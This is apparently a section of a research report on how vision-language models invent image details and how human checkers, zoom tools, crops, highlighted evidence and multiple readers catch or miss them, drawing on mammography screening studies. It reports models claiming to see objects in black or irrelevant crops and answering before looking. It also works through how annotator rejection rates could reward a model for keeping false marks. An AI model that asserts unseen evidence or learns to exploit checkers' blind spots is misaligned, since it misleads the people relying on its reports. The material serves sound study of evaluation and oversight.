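All three models invented answers much more often with the second prompt than with the first. Increasing the pressure further did not steadily raise the rate, which fell at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful wording can trigger the refusals that models learn in safety training.

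The initial jump may have little to do with tone. The first prompt makes it easy to answer "no", while a request for a transcription implies that there is something to transcribe. In one published example, a model answered that the time on a clock was not clearly visible. When told to transcribe the time accurately, it read the clock as about 10:10 and described where both hands pointed. Under the fourth prompt, it repeated 10:10 and remarked that clock advertisements often show that time. Under the fifth, it gave 9:07. The first reading probably came from what clocks in pictures usually show, but it would look like a careful observation to an annotator who saw only that answer.

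Refusals can also mislead. One response declined, on privacy grounds, to give the name on an illegible badge, which wrongly implies that the model could read it. The answer key may also contain errors because it was based on the category of scene. If the image generator accidentally left a name legible, a correct reading could count as an invention.

### Questions that assume a look-alike

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when a question assumes that an absent object is present. It uses 258 COCO photographs and pairs a clearly visible object in each with a similar-looking object that is absent. For example, one photograph shows a newspaper but no magazine. Each photograph comes with four questions.

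| What the question does | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the real object is there | Is there a newspaper? | 97.4% |
| Asks whether the look-alike is there | Is there a magazine? | 77.8% |
| Assumes that a random absent object is there | Which side is the television on? | 72.8% |
| Assumes that the look-alike is there | Which side is the magazine on? | 43.5% |

The averages cover ten models, five of them tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models had little trouble recognising the real objects. They did worst when the question combined a false assumption with something in the picture that partly fitted it. Scores on that question ranged from 1.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

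Reasoning made this worse. For the five models tested with and without reasoning, average accuracy on the last question fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when they reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can interpret weak visual evidence as support for the object it has been told about. So a long explanation of where a detail is and how it looks should not reassure an annotator much.

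An error in this test doesn't always mean the model invented an object. A model that places the "magazine" on the left may have seen the newspaper and adopted the user's name for it. POPE's relabellers had similar trouble with objects that look alike. The model Qwen3.5-Plus chose the pairs of objects, so some objects treated as absent could be present or arguable. Qwen3.5-Plus also had the best score, perhaps partly because it agreed with its own choices.

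People are also open to this kind of suggestion. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people were more likely to report seeing an absent object after a question that presupposed it. An annotator checking a claim about a woman behind glass is safer asking the model whether anyone is inside the shop than asking which side of the glass the woman is on. If the annotator asks in the same conversation, the earlier claim may still influence the answer.

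### How well the strongest models find small details

The models in the last two experiments are weaker than the best systems of late 2026. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must locate a named control, such as a small icon, in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the new model scored 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was far larger at transcribing the many small symbols in printed string quartets. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription.

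These tests measure how well a model finds or reads something that is there, but not how often it reports something that isn't. Precision is more useful for that. Roboflow (2026), which sells computer-vision software, publishes precision for object detection and ran GPT-6 Astra at two levels of effort on the same images.

| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Quicker run | Slower run |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection: precision | 80.5% | 78.3% |
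| Object detection: recall (sensitivity) | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Text: full transcription | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Text: reading a single value | 60.9% | 59.6% |

For detection, the slower run took about five minutes per image instead of 26 seconds. It found more of the labelled objects but still missed about one in five, and slightly more of its claims counted as wrong. The gap between the two text tasks is surprising, since a model that transcribes nearly everything correctly can still give the wrong answer when it has to pick out a particular number.

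About a fifth of the detected objects counted as false, but that figure is an upper limit on the share that were invented. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps enough with a labelled one, so a badly placed box around a real object counts as false. So does a detection of a real object that the labels omit, as the relabelling of COCO showed.

In Roboflow's November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, with 78.0% against 71.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the October version with 87.5%, but that version used five tasks, including counting, so that score isn't comparable with the November ones.

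None of these results comes with a human score, but on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills such as following a line through a tangle, adults score 94.1%. The best model score on the LLM Stats leaderboard for that test is 68.5%, from Kimi K2.6. The leaderboard lists only four models, all with scores reported by their developers, so it doesn't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with people. None of these scores separately measures how well models see faint objects in photographs or small ones in satellite images, the cases where an annotator is most likely to be wrong.

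This gap matters because an annotator's rejections are more often correct when fewer of the model's claims are true, as the earlier count of people behind glass showed. A high average precision that comes mostly from large, obvious objects doesn't justify trusting the model over the annotator on faint ones.

### Signals that people cannot see

Some models give correct answers that no annotator could confirm from the image at any magnification. Google researchers reported in 2018 that a network trained on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients could predict a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors can't normally tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. In 2022, an international team reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on different collections.

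The researchers tested these predictions on patients whose images the network had never seen, comparing its output with what the hospital or the patient had recorded. Like a biopsy, the record does not depend on what anyone sees in the image. Guessing can't produce an AUC of 0.97 across thousands of patients.

A match with the record shows that the image contains some information about the answer, but it doesn't show which feature of the image carries that information. Suppose two clinics supply retinal photographs. Men make up 80% of the patients at one clinic and 20% at the other, and the clinics' cameras produce slightly different colours. A model that has learned only to recognise the camera will get the patient's sex right 80% of the time without using anything in the eye. At a third clinic with a different camera and equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy would drop to about 50%.

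Testing at other hospitals can therefore rule out some shortcuts. The team that studied race did this and also tested several possible explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from recorded diseases gave 0.61, so neither could account for the result. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays. These experiments ruled out some explanations but did not identify the signal. In the retinal study, the researchers mapped the areas that most influenced the predictions. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the central retina, which is too much of the eye to suggest a specific cause.

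As with the texture model for pancreatic cancer, the output is a prediction about the patient, not a perceptual claim. The evidence supports the statement "The record probably lists this patient as male." If a vision-language model adds that it can tell from the shape of the blood vessels, the match with the record doesn't support that explanation, and the model may have made it up.

### Changing the image to test a claim

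The most direct way to separate seeing from guessing is to change the relevant part of the image and check whether the claim changes with it. Imagine 100 photographs of shopfronts, each with a woman faintly visible behind the window. A developer makes two edited copies of each. In one, software removes the woman and fills the gap with matching reflections. In the other, it alters a patch of the same size elsewhere on the window, to show whether editing alone affects the answer. The model describes every version in response to the same neutral prompt. The results might look like this:

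| Version of the photograph | Descriptions that mention a person inside |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 |
| Woman removed | 30 of 100 |
| Another patch altered | 78 of 100 |

An ordinary test would count all 80 mentions in the first row as correct. Removing the woman eliminates 50 of them, and editing an irrelevant patch only 2, so about 48 of the 80 depend on the part of the image where she stood. The model would probably have made most of the others anyway, perhaps because shops usually have people in them. For a single photograph, the developer would need to run the model many times on each version, because its descriptions vary between runs.

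Replacing a detail is often more informative than removing it. If a developer changes one digit on a number plate and the model reports the new digit, the model is unlikely to have guessed it, since nothing else in the picture predicts that digit. The same applies if the developer changes a woman's red coat to blue and the model's description changes to match.

Ahmed and colleagues' comparison works on the same principle, but they swapped the whole image. Their comparison can therefore show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part of it matters.

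Covering a region with a grey box or a blur makes the image unlike most training images, which may change the model's answer for unrelated reasons. The cover may also suggest that something is hidden, since people often blur faces. A realistic fill avoids these problems but can leave other evidence, such as the woman's reflection in a mirror. A model that mentions her because of the reflection is not guessing. If the woman and the reflection are each enough to prompt the claim, removing only one will not change it, even though the model uses both.

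The method also requires a specific region to edit. The signal for sex in a retinal photograph may be spread across the whole image. If so, covering one small patch would hardly affect the prediction, and covering every patch would hide the entire image.

Even a clear result shows only that the claim depends on that part of the image. If the figure behind the glass is a mannequin, a model that mistakes it for a woman will also stop mentioning her when the software removes the figure, so a reviewer would still have to find out what was behind the glass.

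## Trials of zoom tools, image crops and AI assistance for human checkers

To decide whether the figure behind the glass is a woman or a mannequin, a reviewer needs a better view of that part of the photograph. An annotation tool might let the reviewer zoom in, adjust the contrast or work through the image tile by tile. It might also show a box or an enlarged crop where the model's output places the woman. A box or crop saves the reviewer the searching that a zoom tool still requires, but it also suggests what they should find.

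### Zoom, coverage, contrast and time

Magnification makes a small object easier to recognise, but it also shows less of the image at once, so people can more easily skip part of it. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* (Lee, Man and Chan, 2019), 28 engineering students looked for a letter X among 1,500 other letters in an image much larger than the screen. They had no time limit and spent more than five minutes per image on average. They never reported an X that wasn't there, but they missed 43% of the Xs that were present.

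| Magnifier | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| Enlarged view fills the screen | 30% |
| Round lens that moves over the image | 51% |
| Enlarged strip at the top of the screen | 47% |
| Any layout, 2× magnification | 35% |
| Any layout, 3× magnification | 51% |

A window at 3× shows less than half the area it shows at 2×, so students using 3× needed more than twice as many views to cover the image. They did not spend significantly longer on it, which suggests that many stopped before they had covered everything. Students who gave up sooner also tended to miss more targets (correlation −0.68). However, different students used 2× and 3×, with only 14 in each group. Lee and colleagues also did not test anyone without magnification, so their results can't show how much a zoom tool helps.

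The full-screen view did best even though it hid the rest of the image. The surroundings did not help in finding an X, but they often help in a photograph, where a window frame, for example, can show that a pale shape is behind glass. *Design patterns for wildlife‐related camera trap image analysis* describes the same trade-off for people who label photographs of animals. Zooming in on one region hides the others, and a lens can cover the goats next to the ones it enlarges.

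A tool could also make annotators view every tile before they submit an answer. The case for this comes mainly from eye tracking. According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, studies since 1963 have found that people search medical images in individual patterns and cover them unevenly. But viewing every tile would not prevent every miss, because people can look straight at an object without noticing it, as with the gorilla in the lung scans.

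There is less evidence on contrast and time. Lee and colleagues cite a study of semiconductor inspection in which a larger monitor and stronger contrast between target and background improved performance. The comparison of hurried and unhurried pathologists in CAMELYON16 didn't isolate the effect of time. None of these studies had people check a model's claims with and without tiling, contrast controls or extra time, so developers can't use them to predict how much any of these aids would change an annotator's miss rate.

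### Models that zoom in on parts of an image

Many vision-language models now use a zoom tool themselves. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model reasons about the question in text and, if it needs a closer look, writes a command with the coordinates of a rectangle. A program cuts it out of the image and returns it to the model as a new picture. The model can then answer, or crop again from the original or from an earlier crop. The program keeps all the crops, so a person can inspect them afterwards.

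*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) compared two commercial models with and without crops: OpenAI's o3, which popularised the method in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both are older than the best systems of late 2026.

| Test | o3, without and with crops | Gemini 3 Pro, without and with crops |
|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large photographs) | 71.8%, 85.9% | 86.4%, 94.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K (very high-resolution photographs) | 72.1%, 82.0% | 85.6%, 90.1% |
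| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, satellite images and more) | 56.9%, 58.7% | 60.9%, 63.2% |
| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 45.8%, 46.9% | 44.1%, 43.6% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 14 percentage points on the two tests of small details in photographs, but hardly changed on VizWiz. *DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling the resolution helps models read dense charts but makes them less accurate on simple images.

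Training a model to zoom can also improve its accuracy when it doesn't zoom. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models with a zoom tool and tested them with and without it throughout training. At least 70% of the change in accuracy also appeared without the tool.

Ma and colleagues then inspected the hardest questions, which one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, got wrong both before and after training. In 99 cases it had zoomed in before answering, and the crop showed the wrong place in 52 of them. In another 37 the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered wrongly, and in the last 10 the detail was too small or ambiguous even when enlarged. Reviewers also looked at cases where zooming had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They judged that the zoom made sense in 63% of those cases for Qwen2.5-VL,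 and in 93% for Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it to use the tool.

### Crops that do not support the answer

The crops saved from a model's work may not show the object it was asked about, even when its answer is correct. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether any crop contained the object in V* questions that two open models had answered correctly. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of PixelReasoner's. A person who accepted answers only when a crop showed the object would reject the rest. Relying on crops alone can therefore lead to the same mistake as overlooking a detail, so the annotator also needs access to the whole image.

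*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their crops. After a model first zoomed in, the researchers swapped the crop for another image and recorded whether the model then reported seeing the object. FaithTwI is the researchers' own model.

| Model | Claimed to see the object in a correct crop | In a random crop without the object | In a black image |
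|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes reported seeing the object almost every time, even in a black image. For 88% of the questions, it stated or implied an answer before it received the crop, and its final answer matched in 95% of those cases. CodeV, which Hou and colleagues had trained to crop the right region, made the opposite error and usually reported that the object was absent. A language model scored these replies. Four people also labelled a sample without knowing the model or type of image involved, and they agreed with the automatic scores 96% of the time on the swapped images.

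Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fault comes from training questions that a model can answer without zooming. This would let the model ignore the crop, just as guessable questions let it ignore the whole image. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 72% to 83%, while the share of wrong crops in which it claimed to see the object rose from 52% to 100%.

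The researchers first trained FaithTwI on about 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed a model noticing that its first crop had missed the object. A version without these examples claimed to see the object in 96% of wrong crops. The researchers then trained FaithTwI on questions that it answered better when given the correct crop, updating the selection as the model improved. FaithTwI's crops seem to contribute to its answers, since it scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with the tool and 71.5% without it. All four models in the table are small, so the results don't show whether the leading commercial models ignore their crops too.

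A person checking a claim has little need to know whether the model used the crop. If the crop clearly shows a woman behind the glass, the claim is true even if the model guessed. *$R^2$* (2026) makes the related point, in its instructions for judging crops, that a correct answer after zooming doesn't prove that the crop helped. A crop without her is harder to interpret, because she may be in another part of the window.

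Developers can screen crops before people see them. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) gives a second model only the crops and their positions, and instructs it to answer the question or abstain if it can't. The second model's judgements of whether the crops were sufficient agreed with people's in 86% to 90% of cases. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a small model to score whether a crop shows the right place and whether it supports the answer. With these scores, a system using o3 could answer 23% of the V* questions at a 5% error rate. With a scorer trained only to predict whether an answer was correct, it could answer almost none at that error rate.

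Crops can also expose wrong labels. *ZoomGain* (2026) gives two examples from software that drafts questions and answers. One draft answer gave the number on a racing car as 3, and another described a white door handle as silver. Two models that saw only the crop read the number as 8 and the handle as white in all ten attempts, so the software discarded both drafts.

### Showing people the evidence

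The closest thing to a direct trial of highlighted evidence used web pages. In *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), 92 people checked an AI system's answers, some correct and some wrong, about pages that included text, maps and images. Each person did eight tasks. In some, a browser extension highlighted the evidence on the page, for example by drawing boxes around a hall and a car park on a map. In the others, it gave only the answer. With highlighting, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and the average time per task fell from 73 to 67 seconds.

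These figures measure how much better people became at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but they combine both kinds of answer, so they don't show which kind of mistake became rarer. As before, m and s are the shares of true and false claims that a checker rejects. If half the answers were correct, accuracy is (1 − m + s)/2, so s − m rose from 0.30 to 0.54. In training, this difference determines how much more reward a true claim receives on average than an invented one.

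The gain might be smaller for faint details in photographs. Checkers can read a line in a timetable once it is highlighted, but when the highlight is around a pale shape behind glass, they still have to decide what the shape is.

### False marks that people accept

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiologists reject a box that an AI system has drawn in the wrong place. The study used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. An AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the cases and could confirm, dismiss or add boxes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the boxes came from the AI or a person, and whether the second reader knew which.

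| Benign finding that the AI had wrongly marked | False marks that second readers corrected |
|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits) | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Masses | 9 of 42 (21%) |

These percentages are values of s in the earlier notation. Suppose a developer trained the AI on the second readers' verdicts, rewarding each accepted mark and penalizing each rejected one by the same amount. On average, a false mark on a macrocalcification would reduce the model's reward by 0.26, but one on a microcalcification would increase it by 0.08 and one on a mass by 0.57, so the model would learn to keep marking benign masses.

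The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, mostly on small masses or subtle asymmetries, but no correct marks made by a human first reader. Knowing the source doesn't explain the dismissals, because the reader knew the mark was the AI's in seven cases and didn't know in six. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's many false marks may have overloaded the readers, or that its boxes may have fitted the tumours poorly.

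Telling readers whether the marks came from the AI or a person modestly raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%. Readers were also more likely to correct a wrong AI reading than a wrong human one. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a person did), mainly because the AI made more false marks. The unusually high share of cancers may have made readers more vigilant than in ordinary screening, so the correction rates may not apply there.

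Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested it with nine readers, who examined scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI marks. Some marks were false, pointing to harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

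*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a category for the whole mammogram, which a reader may find harder to dispute than a box around something recognisably harmless.

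Warnings about a system's mistakes may help if they are strong enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning made no difference to people searching mammograms, while a stronger one reduced their reliance on the system. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. It also notes that nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound.

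A developer therefore has to weigh the two effects of a box against each other. Take the earlier annotator with m = 0.3 and s = 0.95, and suppose that boxes changed these values to those of Sossavi and colleagues' second readers. Those readers rejected about 45% of false marks of the three types in the table and, if about half of the correct first readings were the AI's, roughly 8% of its correct ones. For 1,000 claims from a model with a precision of 0.9, the effect would be:

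| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 270 | 72 |
| False claims accepted | 5 | 55 |
| All mistakes | 275 | 127 |
| s − m | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The annotator would make fewer than half as many mistakes, which is good for a benchmark's answer key. But training would reward true claims over invented ones by a smaller margin. A box widens that margin only if it lowers the annotators' rejection rate by more percentage points for true claims than for false ones. A radiologist's figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with photographs.

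### Who looks first

The model's box might do less harm if annotators search the image before they see it marked. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared different orders of searching and seeing the box, using students who had just learned to recognise cancers in mammograms. Each student viewed 1,000 images per condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. Boxes marked most of the cancers correctly, but some were in the wrong place, and a quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

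In her first experiment, the box appeared either with the image or only if the student asked for it after answering. Students asked for it on 34% of images. When they had to ask, they missed more cancers than when the box appeared with the image (32% compared with 26%), but wrongly reported cancer less often (17% compared with 30%).

In the second experiment, students either saw the box with the image or saw the box only after answering. Answering first cut misses from 29% to 21%, with no significant change in how often students wrongly reported cancer. Kunar concluded that clinics should let readers search first by default.

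The drop in misses came mainly from images that contained a cancer but had the box in the wrong place. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so a student who mistook the boxed area for a cancer was marked correct even though the cancer was elsewhere in the image. Their second answers took about half a second on average, which leaves little time for a new search. Kunar acknowledges that some students may have responded to the wrong area. Part of the benefit may be an artefact of the scoring.

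Answering first also made students miss more cancers when the box was in the right place. They missed 11% if they had answered first and 6% if they saw the box from the start. Some may have stuck to their original answer. An annotator who has already decided that the shop is empty might likewise dismiss a correct box around the woman.

| Order | Mistake it reduces | Mistake it may increase |
|---|---|---|
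| Person searches, then sees the box | Missing an object when the box is in the wrong place (uncertain) | Dismissing a correct box |
| Person searches, then may ask for the box | Accepting a false box | Missing an object that the box would have shown |
| Model marks the image before the person looks | Missing an object that the box marks correctly | Accepting a false box |

The last row also covers showing the image and the box together, because the person sees the same screen either way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a model can also sort the images before anyone reads them. Each reader then gets a batch with more or fewer cancers than usual, which can change how readily they report one.

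Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of an image on their first pass if they expected to see the computer's marks afterwards. She also cites a comparison in which readers did better when boxes were available on request than when they appeared automatically, although cancers were common in that experiment and some images appeared more than once.

A box can also guide the search without naming the object. An annotator could look at the enlarged part of the window and write down what is there before reading the model's claim. This would avoid some of the influence that Penquitt and colleagues measured when they suggested a category to people labelling kitchen objects. The annotator would still know that something in the crop had drawn attention, unless the project also included crops of empty glass. None of these experiments tested this procedure.

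## Multiple annotators and blinded review of model-proposed findings

A second or third annotator may see the woman behind the glass after the first missed her. How much that helps depends on whether the annotators tend to miss the same things and how the project combines their answers.

If three annotators work separately, each misses 30% of real details, and their misses are unrelated, all three miss a given detail 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Adding annotators does not help when the detail is invisible at the resolution on their screens, because all of them miss it every time. The table also covers a hard detail that each annotator misses 95% of the time and an invented detail that each accepts 5% of the time.

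| Rule | Ordinary detail missed | Hard detail missed | Invented detail accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one annotator | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| Take the majority of three | 21.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Accept if any of the three does | 2.7% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

A majority vote corrects scattered errors well, especially wrong acceptances. But it will almost certainly reject a hard detail, because the one annotator who sees it is usually outvoted by two who don't. When most annotators would miss a detail, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single annotator.

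An average miss rate can hide this problem. In the earlier example, annotators missed 2% of people in the open and 95% of people behind glass, or about 30% overall. A majority vote among three annotators leaves the overall rate at 30%, and accepting anything that at least one of them sees lowers it only to 26%.

The rule "any one sees it, then check" keeps more real details than a majority vote, provided that the check is better than the first look. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true and each of three annotators misses 30% of ordinary details. A majority vote accepts 706 true claims and about one false one. If a fourth annotator of the same ability checks every claim that any of the three accepted, the rule accepts only 613 true claims and, again, about one false one. If the fourth annotator works from an enlarged crop and misses only 5%, it accepts 832 true claims.

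### Estimating each annotator's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates when the right answers are unknown. It starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and compares each annotator's answers with it to estimate a miss rate m and a rate s of rejecting false claims. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each claim is to be true, and repeats both steps with the updated probabilities until the estimates stabilize.

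With prevalence π, the recalculation is

P(claim is true) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

A is the probability of the annotators' answers if the claim is true. It is the product of a factor of 1 − m for each annotator who accepted the claim and a factor of m for each who rejected it. B is the probability of the same answers if the claim is false, calculated the same way but with 1 − s for each acceptance and s for each rejection.

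Suppose that 10% of claims are true, a careful annotator misses 10% of real details, two hasty annotators each miss 60%, and each of the three accepts 1% of invented details. If the careful annotator accepts a claim and the other two reject it, the probability of those verdicts is 0.324 if the claim is true (A) and 0.0098 if it is false (B). The claim therefore has a 79% chance of being true, even though two of the three annotators rejected it.

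Multiplying the rates is valid only if annotators' errors are independent for regions with the same true label, and they aren't when some details are harder to see than others. For example, a set of 1,000 image regions might include 70 with a person in the open, 30 with a person behind glass, and 900 that are empty. If three annotators each miss 2% of the first group and 95% of the second, and wrongly mark 1% of the empty regions, all three will reject about 26 of the 30 regions with a person behind glass, just as they reject most empty regions. The method therefore estimates a miss rate of about 2%, when the real rate is 30%.

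The method also gives too little weight to a lone annotator who is right. Only one annotator marks each of about 31 regions, and 4 of those regions contain a person behind glass. The method gives each of the 31 a 0.3% chance of containing a person, although the real share is about 13%. More images would not correct the error. Later versions also estimate how difficult each item is, which helps when some annotators see the detail, but they still cannot distinguish three rejections of a person nobody could see from three rejections of an empty window.

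### How often two radiologists miss the same cancer

Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on shared misses, because in many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in one Norwegian sample, 23% of the cancers found at screening were detected by only one of the two radiologists. If both had been required to agree, those cancers would have been missed.

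The same figure can be used to estimate how many cancers both radiologists should miss if their misses are unrelated. If each radiologist finds a share d of the visible cancers, the share of detected cancers that only one of them finds is 2(1 − d)/(2 − d). This equals 23% when d is 87%, so both should miss 0.13 × 0.13, or under 2%, of the visible cancers.

A rough comparison suggests that radiologists miss the same cancers about three or four times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* reports 5,977 cancers found at screening and 1,812 interval cancers, which appeared between screenings. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who know about the cancer can see 20 to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. That would mean screening missed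 360 to 450 visible cancers, or 6 to 7% of all the visible ones. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples, people see more in hindsight, and one reader may have flagged some of these cancers before colleagues dismissed them.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had independently read as normal. Two other radiologists compared the earlier and later images, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on the earlier mammogram but that the original readers had not seen them or had not acted on them. About half had left no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, and the rest had left signs too slight to justify action.

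Two AI models found 83% and 80% of the cancers in the missed group, compared with 90% and 87% of the others. Both models also did better on cancers when the radiologists closely agreed on their position. Some cancers thus seem hard for both people and models to detect, which makes a model less useful as a second opinion than its overall accuracy suggests.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding a model could identify more than 82% of the cancers that double reading misses. That would follow only if the models had read the earlier mammograms. But the models also found 87 to 89% of the cancers that had left no visible sign on those mammograms, so they had probably read the later ones, on which the tumours were easier to see.

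A model can still add more than a second person if it makes different errors. In the German study of software as a third reader, Lehnen and colleagues compared combinations of readers on the same 115 cancers.

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found | Cases sent to a meeting | Share of those cases with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 9.9% |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 7.5% |
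| One radiologist and the software | 111 | 1,848 | 6.0% |
| Two radiologists and the software | 115 | 2,264 | 5.1% |

If the radiologists' misses had been unrelated, two of them would both have missed about 6 of the 115 cancers. They both missed 10, and the real number may be higher, because the 115 exclude any cancer that the software also missed. This exclusion is also why the last row shows a perfect score.

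One radiologist with the software found more cancers than two radiologists did, though the difference could be due to chance. The software found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often appear as a subtle distortion of the tissue, compared with 7 for the average radiologist. It found fewer triple-negative cancers than the average radiologist did (8 of 12, compared with 10).

### Checking what only one reader has flagged

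Screening programmes often check a finding if any one reader sees it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch region where the second radiologist could not see the first one's decision. Per 1,000 women, adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of women called back from 30 to 36. The second reader therefore added 7 or 8 callbacks for each additional cancer found, compared with about 5 per cancer for the first reader alone.

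Staff can first filter the disagreements in a meeting. At one screening unit, described in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), staff discussed 815 women about whom the two readers had disagreed. They called back 312 and found 40 cancers, all of which a rule requiring both readers to agree would have missed. But staff also dismiss real cancers at these meetings. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women dismissed at a meeting later had more interval cancers than women cleared by both readers.

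Radiologists at these meetings may also treat a finding differently if they know software proposed it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI was the third reader.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women called back | Cancer among those called back |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
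| The software | 4.6% | 22% |
| The software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| The software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 flags from the software alone, about 46 patients were called back and 10 cancers were detected, compared with 142 callbacks and 5 cancers for flags from one radiologist. The software's flags led to twice as many detected cancers, even though the meetings acted on them only about a third as often. Either the radiologists held the software to a stricter standard, or its false flags were easier to recognise. The investigators planned to count later cancers among the dismissed cases, which would help show which explanation is right.

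*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany saw a software warning on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Without follow-up of the other 1,156 examinations, nobody can tell how many of the rejected warnings pointed to real cancers.

Hiding earlier opinions makes the second judgement more independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson et al., 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women in England, where some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second and others showed it. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, hiding the decision made almost no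 difference to how often the second disagreed.

These centres sent every disagreement to arbitration, so a second reader who agrees with a false alarm may prevent anyone from checking it. When the first reader's decision was hidden, 22.1% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 20.6% when it was visible. The cancer detection rate was about the same. However, the centres weren't assigned at random. First readers also called back fewer women at centres that used blinding, although they had no earlier decision to see, so other differences between centres explain at least part of the result. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison without arbitration in which blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% but led to more biopsies that found no cancer.

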